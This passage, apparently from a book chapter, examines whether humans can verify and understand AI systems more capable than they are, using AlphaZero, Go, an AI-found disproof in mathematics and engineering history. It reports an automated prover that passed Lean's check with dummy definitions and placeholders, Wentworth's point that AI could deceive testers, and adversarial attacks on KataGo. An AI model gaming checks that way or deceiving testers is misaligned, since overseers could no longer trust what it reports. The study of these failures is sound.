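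In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people did not already have. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with continuations it had considered and rejected, then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the preferred continuation.

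Suppose the network's activity consisted of only two numbers, 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 2 in the rejected one. The first number is higher in the preferred line, so it might represent the idea behind the choice. The researchers searched layers of 16,384 numbers each and favoured patterns that used as few of those numbers as possible.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it passed two tests. First, they checked whether they could teach it to another machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they checked whether the concept was new by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reproduce it, and kept it only if AlphaZero's did better.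 This test eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

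| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could gain. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a black pawn could attack it by advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king less secure, although the extra bishop move seems wasted. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and stands better if the pawn has advanced but loses if it has not. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained how the pawn's advance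 spoiled Black's plans and gave White something to attack. Because the grandmaster could say what depended on what, he or she understood this plan in the philosophers' sense.

The concept connecting the puzzles was harder to grasp. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position while restricting the opponent's, and warn that this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards. A grandmaster who studied another concept found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

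The study is so small that one or two lucky answers would noticeably change a player's score. All four grandmasters received the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. They may have improved partly because the first puzzles had taught them to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think players of this strength do so anyway. The researchers used only concepts that had already proved teachable to a machine, so the results provide little evidence about the many they discarded. Even so, they found some ideas that were rare or absent in human games and that people could begin to use after studying a few examples.

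### Professional Go after 2016

Professional Go players have learned from programs much stronger than they are. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached a rating above 3,900, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. After losing to an earlier version in 2017, the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as Gobet and Sala report in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

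*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the best moves that KataGo, a superhuman program, could find. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the human's gave 52%, the human's move scored 100 minus the three-point difference, or 97. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available the following year.

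Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, a move that led to an unrecorded sequence was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was about 0.1 points worse.

Players had evidently learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested for memorization in several ways. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game has reached a position that no professional has faced before. It also improved in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorized sequence would no longer help.

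The records do not show whether players could explain what they had learned, or prove that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence about the cause. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. KataGo's evaluations are also estimates, and programs of its kind have hidden flaws, but its evaluations are far more accurate than any human's.

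The gains were modest compared with the gap between professionals and the programs. *Computers and chess masters* reports another study, by Choi and colleagues, in which the average quality of moves rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years. Professionals learned enough to play better than earlier generations, but not enough to predict the programs or compete with them.

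### Why checking can be easier than finding

A Go player who doubts a program's advice usually cannot prove it right or wrong. She can consult another program or play on and see who wins, but the result of one game is weak evidence about a single move. Other answers come with evidence that lets people quickly check whether they are right.

Suppose someone must find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 54,173,879. If she divides by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, she will fail nearly 900 times before she reaches 6,841. But if somebody gives her 6,841 and 7,919, she can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence that lets a person check a claim with little work and without trusting whoever supplied it.

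The difference in difficulty between multiplying two primes and recovering them from their product grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught in schools takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do in an instant. No publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover the two primes from their product within a human lifetime, though nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

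A proof is a certificate that a theorem is true. Finding a proof requires choosing among many approaches, most of which fail, while checking it requires following only the one that worked. The reader, or the program that checks a formal proof, can therefore be much less capable than whoever found it.

### An AI disproof that mathematicians could check

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length one give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal also has length one gives five. For large n, Erdős found arrangements based on a square grid in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the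 number of pairs would stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

The model found arrangements that beat this limit. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a version that the nine mathematicians checked, simplified and rewrote. It uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with solutions of equations, such as √2 or the imaginary number i. Roughly, the construction works like this:

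1. Choose a number field and represent each of its numbers by a point in a space made of many planes. The number has a position in each plane.
2. Find a large set of special numbers that lie exactly one unit from zero in every plane at once.
3. Take a regular lattice of points that contains the special numbers, and keep the part inside a bounded region. Adding a special number to a lattice point well inside the region gives another lattice point in the region, exactly one unit away in every plane.
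4. Keep the positions in one plane and ignore the others. The pairs are still exactly one unit apart.

Erdős's grid uses one fairly simple number field. The new construction uses an infinite sequence of larger ones, chosen so that the count of special numbers grows quickly enough to break his limit. Number theorists already knew how to build such a sequence, but nobody had used it to solve this problem.

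The first explicit improvement was tiny, with the exponent in the simplified proof exceeding 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The number of points, n, would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n raised to this exponent was even twice n, so no one could have found the effect by drawing examples. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, raised the exponent to about 1.014. Mathematicians therefore checked the answer, simplified its proof, and then strengthened the result.

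Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to examine the proof, wrote that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Victor Wang thought it helped that the whole argument could be written in a few pages for readers with some graduate training in number theory. People might have been less willing to check a longer proof.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* gives several reasons why people had missed the counterexample. Most believed Erdős and spent their time trying to prove him right. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields, but kept their degree (a measure of their size) within a fixed limit. Sawin explained that with any one field the natural calculation gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so it gives no reason to try larger fields. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that if the experts who studied the proof had spent as long looking for a counterexample,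 they would have found one. But they had no particular reason to look for one without the model's claim.

Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For the unit distance result, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number fields of increasing degree. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and that the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated earlier solution of a related problem would be quite a bit longer. If he is right, the unit distance result shows that people can understand an answer that had escaped them for 80 years, but that answer was relatively easy to explain. The result is weaker evidence that people could understand proofs whose ideas would be new to every expert.

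The nine mathematicians also understood the proof without understanding the model. They could read some of its recorded reasoning, in which it tried many ideas, most of them for counterexamples. The model had built its series of number fields in a slightly more awkward way than necessary. The only clue to why was one line in the record about possible "nuisances", but the mathematicians did not need to know the reason to be confident in the theorem.

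Wood warned that it will often be easier for an AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Readers can accept a wrong proof because they are tired or because its steps look familiar. A program that checks formal proofs has neither weakness, which is why mathematicians tried to formalize the result in Lean.

### What a formal check leaves to people

The automated system in *LeanMarathon* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) failed to formalize the disproof. The argument needs a lot of number theory that nobody had yet added to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The system replaced a number field with a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, but the code proved nothing about actual number fields. The system got no further because later steps needed properties the dummy lacked.

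Lean's logic was correct. It checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given, but it cannot check whether a definition named "number field" matches what mathematicians mean by it. If someone defines "prime" as "equal to 7", Lean will accept a proof that every prime is 7. A person therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not necessarily the thousands of lines between them.

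*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a partial formalization of the disproof in 14,831 lines of Lean. It assumes two theorems from earlier research, whose statements the researchers compared with the published versions by hand. A separate formalization by the program Aleph Prover takes about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two theorems. Both formalizations establish that the disproof is correct if those theorems are. Number theorists have good reason to trust the theorems, but Lean has not checked them here. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues from the two attempts that formal checking uses human expertise as well as saving it, since people have to build the libraries and know what each line means.

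### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, which the company selected after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that by late November about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. Most of the others depended on human readers to check them.

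OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign in one argument, which also undermined two related papers, and it revised 14 more (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

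Some manuscripts were too badly written to check easily. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This does not show that the proof was wrong or beyond human understanding. A clear writer might have made the same argument easy to follow.

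Other mathematicians have since built on OpenAI's work. Human experts later worked out the ideas behind one of the October results, the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A separate paper, *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026), uses OpenAI's Lean proof of what the paper calls a five-colour theorem. The project copied the proof's 70 files, compiled them from source, and had Lean recheck them together with the library they depend on. Anyone who wants to rely on the new result can repeat the check.

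The release also shows that checking a result can take longer than finding it when the checker is much slower than the finder. OpenAI said the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If a human referee needed a month for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take 60 years of work. A formal proof largely removes this difficulty, because a computer can do the long part of the check and people need only examine what the proof establishes.

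### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker can sometimes verify a claim by asking questions instead of reading a written proof. In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. For example, the colour-blind man who relied on his wife to pick out red things can test her claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she can always answer correctly. If they are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

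The same approach can check calculations too long for the verifier to perform. Take the formula x + 2xy + 3y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four possible values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so their sum is 10. A verifier could check this sum as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 10.
2. The verifier asks for a formula that gives the subtotal for each x, with both values of y already added together. An honest prover answers 4x + 3. This gives 3 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1, and the two add up to 10 as claimed.
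3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 58, for which the prover's formula gives 235.
4. The verifier puts 58 into the original formula, which gives 58 when y is 0 and 177 when y is 1. These also add up to 235, so the answers agree.

A prover who claimed that the sum was 11 would have to give a false formula for the subtotals. The false formula and the true one describe different straight lines, which cross at most once. If the verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, it has at most a one in a million chance of missing the false claim.

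The verifier could have done the whole sum with only two variables, but 50 variables have about a quadrillion combinations of 0s and 1s. For a formula of the same simple kind, the verifier needs only 50 rounds of questions, one for each variable, and a single calculation with the original formula at the end. A false claim would pass with a probability of at most 50 in a million.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved, roughly, that a fast verifier can use this approach to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. These problems include who wins in many board games with a limit on the number of moves. A person could in theory become almost certain that White has a forced win without being able to follow the winning strategy.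 In practice the prover would still have to do an enormous calculation, and the verifier would not learn why White wins.

### Plans that come without a certificate

To check an answer in any of these ways, people must be able to state precisely what they want. The claim must also have a certificate they can check or be verifiable through a series of questions. Factoring a number meets both conditions, but many things people might want from a more intelligent system meet neither.

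Suppose a system proposes a plan to improve a city's hospitals. "Improve" could mean fewer deaths, shorter waits or lower costs, and officials may disagree about how much each matters. If they settle on fewer deaths in hospital, the plan might meet that target by sending dying patients home. They can add a rule against that, but a system with more knowledge of hospitals than they have may find other unwanted ways to meet the target.

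Even if they stated the aim perfectly, they would have no certificate that the plan achieves it. Whether fewer people die depends on how doctors, patients and diseases behave, which nobody can determine from the plan alone. A formal proof could show that the plan works in a mathematical model of the hospitals, but somebody would still have to establish that the model is accurate. As Park points out, a valid proof can rest on false premises, and this is also true of proofs that an AI is safe.

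A new design raises the same difficulty when people do not know the relevant science. Engineers can calculate whether an ordinary bridge will carry a given load because they have a well-tested theory of how steel behaves. The medieval reader of the air-conditioner sketch had no such theory, so he could only build the machine and see whether the room got cooler.

Officials can often do something similar by trying a plan in two hospitals before extending it to the rest. A trial gives them evidence, but it may not reveal harm that takes years to appear or that happens only when every hospital adopts the plan. Some plans also cannot be tried on a small scale or undone. Officials may still be able to check parts of the plan exactly. A clerk can confirm in a few minutes that the proposed timetable never puts a surgeon in two operating theatres at once, but this is almost no evidence of whether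 fewer patients will die.

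## Whether engineering requires understanding

When people cannot check what a system proposes, they have to rely on its builders having made it well. According to an old view, nobody could build a system more intelligent than himself, because a maker must surpass what he makes, or at least understand it. The theologian William Paley reasoned similarly about God. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts his argument that an object as intricate as a watch needs a watchmaker, so living things, which are also intricate, must have a creator. Dennett calls this way of thinking the "trickle-down theory of creation" in a passage that Patrick Durusau quotes on his blog.

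Evolution is a counterexample to both versions of the claim. Natural selection has no mind and understands nothing, but it produced people. In 1868 Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that the theory made "Absolute Ignorance" the craftsman. He wrote that Darwin apparently thought "it is not requisite to know how to make" a "perfect and beautiful machine" in order to make it. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, accepts the complaint as a true description of Darwin's discovery. He compares it with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

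Someone can find an intricate arrangement without understanding it, as a thief can with a combination lock. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion combinations, far too many to try. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 100 tries, even if he has no idea what is inside the lock. If the lock gives no sign until all ten digits are right, he may have to try all 10 billion combinations. Natural selection also accumulates small improvements, although it has no fixed combination to reach.

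Evolution shows that a process can produce intelligence without understanding it, but not that an engineer can get the result she wants that way. Natural selection had no purpose, and it took billions of years, during which most species died out. If we loosely describe it as aiming to spread genes, humans fit that aim poorly, since they invented contraception. An engineer wants a particular result by a particular date and has to consider the consequences of her failures.

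### Inventions that came before their theory

Engineers have often built useful things before anyone could explain them. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun lists the telescope, which came before the theory of optics, the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane, which came before aerodynamics. LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook when he wrote this in 2017, thinks this order is natural because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. His claim that the computer also came before computer science is doubtful, because Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, about a decade before engineers built electronic ones.

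Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824. Watt lacked this theory, but he understood that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder it had just cooled, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. He could do this without knowing what heat is. Isaac Newton made a similar point in 1711, when he defended his theory of gravity against Leibniz. He wrote that a clockmaker can understand the movements of a clock without knowing why its weight falls (quoted in *Natural selection according to Darwin*).

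Steam engine builders used safety margins to compensate for some of what they did not know. A boilermaker unsure of his iron's strength could build a boiler that should hold several times its working pressure. Boilers still exploded, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Engineers learned from such disasters about corrosion, bad plates and faulty valves. Each explosion, however terrible, left boilers elsewhere intact and people alive who could improve them.

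Doctors relied on careful observation of patients in place of a theory of how drugs work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971, when he showed that it stops the body from making certain substances involved in pain and inflammation. By then, doctors had learned from experience which doses helped and which did harm. Experience did not protect patients from thalidomide, which went on sale as a sedative in 1957. Its makers had not established that it was safe in pregnancy, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities.

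Farmers bred cattle and wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They worked in small steps from animals and plants they already knew, did not breed from the failures, and could slaughter a bull that turned out to be dangerous.

The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti studied what aeronautical engineers knew and how they had learned it. One of his cases is the series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. Designers had no theory that reliably predicted which propeller shape would suit a given aircraft, so Durand and Lesley systematically varied the shape of model propellers, tested them in a wind tunnel and drew charts of the results that designers could use.

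Durand and Lesley still needed some theory to apply their measurements to larger propellers. Roughly, a model behaves like a full-size propeller of the same shape if both move forward by the same fraction of their diameter in each turn. They could use this rule to work out which measurements on a small propeller applied to a large, untested one, but they could not predict a propeller's efficiency from the rule alone.

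### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading AI conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. He said in his speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". Machine learning means making programs by training them on data. Synced (2017), a publication that covers AI, reported that he credited alchemy with working and leading to many inventions. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but wanted something better for systems that affect people's health or public debate.

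LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He warned that the field had already made a serious mistake by insisting on theory. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would find a good solution. Using only methods you can analyse, he wrote, is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He thought blaming researchers for the missing theory was like criticising Watt for not being Carnot.

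Replying to the reactions in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explains that he and Rahimi wanted better experiments more than mathematics. They were not asking researchers to wait for a theory or to slow down invention. They objected to people who try things until something works and then give "because it worked" as the only reason. For example, researchers adjust their networks until the usual training method fits them. A method that fits the training data faster may then do worse on new data, and someone who knows only that the old combination worked cannot explain why.

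One example in Rahimi's speech shows why explanations are useful. A system stopped working after a small change in how it rounded numbers, which made the training method look mysteriously fragile. A colleague then found that the program had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made it divide by zero. The explanation showed that an ordinary bug was to blame rather than the training method. *Google AI Expert* reports that in 2018 Rahimi and others proposed routine experiments of this sort, such as removing parts of a program one at a time to see which matter.

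LeCun defended the freedom to invent before there is a theory, and his examples support him. Rahimi was more concerned with what people need to know before they rely on an invention, which the history of the telescope does not settle. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptography teacher's comment on the dispute, compares alchemy with cryptography before it had a modern theory. In that period, a cipher seemed secure if its designer and his colleagues could not break it. The Vigenère cipher passed every test its users thought of, and people called it indecipherable for centuries. But an enemy could try attacks its users had not thought of, and in 1863 Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it.

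### The argument from untested conditions

The best argument that engineers need understanding is about reliability:

1. Tests cover only some of the conditions that a system will meet.
2. A capable system will meet, or create, conditions that nobody has tested.
3. Only an understanding of why the system works supports conclusions about those conditions.
4. Some failures cannot be repaired afterwards.
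5. So people who release a capable system that could fail in such a way need to understand it first.

One answer to the first premise is that engineers can use a random sample to learn about cases they have not tested. Suppose a system succeeds in all of 3,000 randomly chosen uses. If it failed on average once in 1,000 uses, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so its makers can be fairly confident that it fails less often than that, even if they have no idea how it works.

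But the sample must come from the same conditions that the system will meet later, and it reveals little about very rare disasters. To show by sampling that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, its makers would need about three billion uses without a failure. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (Mao and Hong, 2025) argues that statistical quality control is also hard to apply to AI models because it compares what a product does with what it should do, and assumes that the differences follow a stable pattern. For most requests to an AI model, nobody can specify the expected answer in advance. This matters less for failures that anyone can recognise, such as a car crash, than for subtly bad advice.

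One objection to the second premise is that engineers can keep conditions familiar. They can run a driverless train on a fenced track, or introduce a driverless car one district at a time. Many useful systems will never need to leave a narrow domain. But a system's success can change the conditions it works in. A trading program that earns money in a test may move prices once thousands of investors use it. A system that searches for good plans is also likely to find some that nobody considered, as when Bird and Layzell's program built a radio instead of an oscillator. The owners of such a system could forbid all unfamiliar kinds of plan, but they would lose many of the good ideas they wanted a more intelligent system to find.

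Redundancy can let an engineer tolerate failures that she cannot predict, which seems to make the third premise unnecessary. If each of two systems fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million uses. But two systems with a common flaw can fail at the same moment, so someone has to know something about the causes of the failures to know whether they will be independent. In 1970, most American maize shared a trait that seed companies had bred into it to make hybrid seed cheaper to produce. A new strain of fungus attacked plants with this trait and destroyed about 15% of the national crop.

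Even a demanding test can mislead people who do not understand what it does. Before the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, its makers subjected parts of the cabin to much more than the normal pressure. One of these sections later survived thousands of simulated flights. But in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, each after fewer than 1,300 flights. Investigators concluded that the earlier overload had made the metal in the test section more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers.

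These cases support the third premise only if "understanding" can be partial. Durand and Lesley could use one rule about proportions to apply their measurements to new propellers. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to play well in positions no one had seen, because they knew how it chose its moves. An engineer has to know what the result depends on and whether those things will stay the same, and a sound grasp of the principle may be enough for that.

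The fourth premise is only that *some* failures are beyond repair. The usual objection is that gradual deployment lets people find failures while they are still small. De Havilland redesigned the Comet, and later models flew for decades. But gradual deployment does not help with a failure that appears only at full scale or after everybody has come to depend on the system. The premise is probably false for a photo-sharing service, whose makers can reasonably rely on trial and error. The argument is strong where the conditions are new and one failure could prevent another attempt.

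### When trial and error stops working

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) asks when this method fails for AI. Two already familiar reasons are that an AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that the first attempt has to succeed, and that an AI might behave well only to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth is more interested in failures that can happen without either.

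People can hide problems while trying to remove them. Wentworth imagines a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on the manager's screen. The programmers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others. Wentworth thinks the same thing happens with a common way of training AI models, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

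Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the people rating it can notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model is much better. But the raters miss the remaining ten, so their ratings no longer give any sign that something is wrong. Wentworth calls this method "uniquely terrible", which seems too harsh given that it removed 90 faults. His warning is sound if people then treat the absence of reported faults as evidence that none remain.

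People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power his house. The generator works as promised, and he shares the plans with the world. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, and he could not have found out by running more tests of the generator as a power source.

He could ask an AI which questions to ask, but he might be as unable to judge the answer as the medieval reader was to judge the air-conditioner sketch. In Wentworth's version, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another that it lets people see distant places. The lord could make some and light it, but he would be following a dangerous recipe from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

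Evidence of harm sometimes comes too late to prevent it. Lead made petrol engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have shown what decades of exhaust fumes did to people's brains. The example is less clear than Wentworth suggests, because doctors already knew that lead was poisonous and some warned against the fuel in the 1920s. But their warnings show how understanding can help, because what they knew about lead let them foresee harm long before anyone could measure the damage to a generation of children.

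Wentworth thinks the most fundamental failure occurs when nobody can measure the goal. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages win Bob's vote, but not whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the campaign has helped Bob decide well.

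Trial and error may still work for advanced AI, and people can improve it by looking for faults in new ways, getting evidence sooner or trying dangerous things on a small scale. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response, considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it reliably accepts correction. Its author leaves the possibility open but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.

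### A losing pattern in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the superhuman program that researchers used to judge professional players' moves, had been public since 2019. Many professionals and amateurs played against it or used it to analyse games. If its makers had judged it by its results against ordinary opponents, they would have found almost nothing wrong.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, and let it use a copy of KataGo to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first learned to make KataGo end the game too early, which worked when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they found a much more serious flaw.

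In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded and captured it. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a setting much stronger than the best human players. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

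The attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs. Its method was simple enough for one of the researchers, a strong player, to learn from its games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. More calculation did not remove the flaw. With ten million steps of search for each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

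Other programs had the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People later used the ring pattern to beat several more. Someone who consulted three Go programs as a safeguard would therefore have had less protection than she thought.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to the program's training. The old attacker soon stopped beating versions that searched ahead even a little. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions and two repairs of their own. For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built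 a new program around a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each version. The table gives results for defenders that used about 65,000 search steps per move, including one result from the summary in *Beyond the Board* (2024).

| Defending program | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more of them | 56% |
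| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 78% |

All four attackers used some version of the ring. The figures can't be used to rank the repairs, because the attackers had different amounts and kinds of training. Another attacker found a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when that version searched less.

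The repairs did make successful attacks take more compute, and one new attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version searched eight times as far. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. But a human beginner can learn to avoid every form of the trap from a short explanation, whereas the programs learned to avoid one form and then lost to the next.

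In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that KataGo is vulnerable to rings because it learns by playing against itself, and rings are rare in those games. What it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. There are also an enormous number of possible rings, which differ in their size, the stones inside them and the groups around them, and each attacker needs to find only one that works.

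This case supports the first three premises of the argument from untested conditions. KataGo's excellent record came from games in which rings hardly ever mattered, and an opponent could choose to make them matter. The case does not support the fourth premise, because a lost game of Go does little harm and Wu could keep improving the program. It also gives some support to people who favour testing, since an automatic search found the flaw and no theory of KataGo's network had predicted it. Makers of other systems can run such searches before release. But each repaired version had done well against the attackers its makers knew about, and they could not infer from this how it would do against the next attacker.

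A programmer can be surer of a short routine that she has written herself. To count the empty points next to a group of Go stones, a routine can start from one stone, mark it, move to every unmarked neighbour of the same colour, and repeat until none are left. It then counts each empty point beside the marked stones once. Because the routine never returns to a marked stone, it cannot circle a ring of stones forever, and the programmer can see that it will work for a group of any shape, including shapes that have never appeared in a game. Judging whether a group will survive is much harder, and programmers have exact routines for only some cases, which is one reason they turned to training.

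## What the makers of a trained AI know about it

The programmer who wrote the Go routine knows why each line is there. If she instead trains a network to judge positions, she makes different choices and knows different things about the result. Deep Blue and a large language model illustrate the difference.

### What people chose and what training found

Deep Blue's team wrote its search and most of its evaluation, the rules that score the positions where the search stops. The evaluation recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file (one with no pawns in the rook's way), and the team set most of the patterns' point values by hand with help from grandmasters. If the program moved its rooks to open files too often, the team could find the value for that pattern and lower it. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move in a losing position. The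 team traced the move to a bug, which they fixed before the next game.

The makers of a language model choose its architecture, the text it learns from, the objective (at first, to predict the next word) and the procedure that adjusts its weights. They do not choose the weights themselves. Training finds them roughly like this:

1. The weights start as random numbers, so the model's first predictions are worthless.
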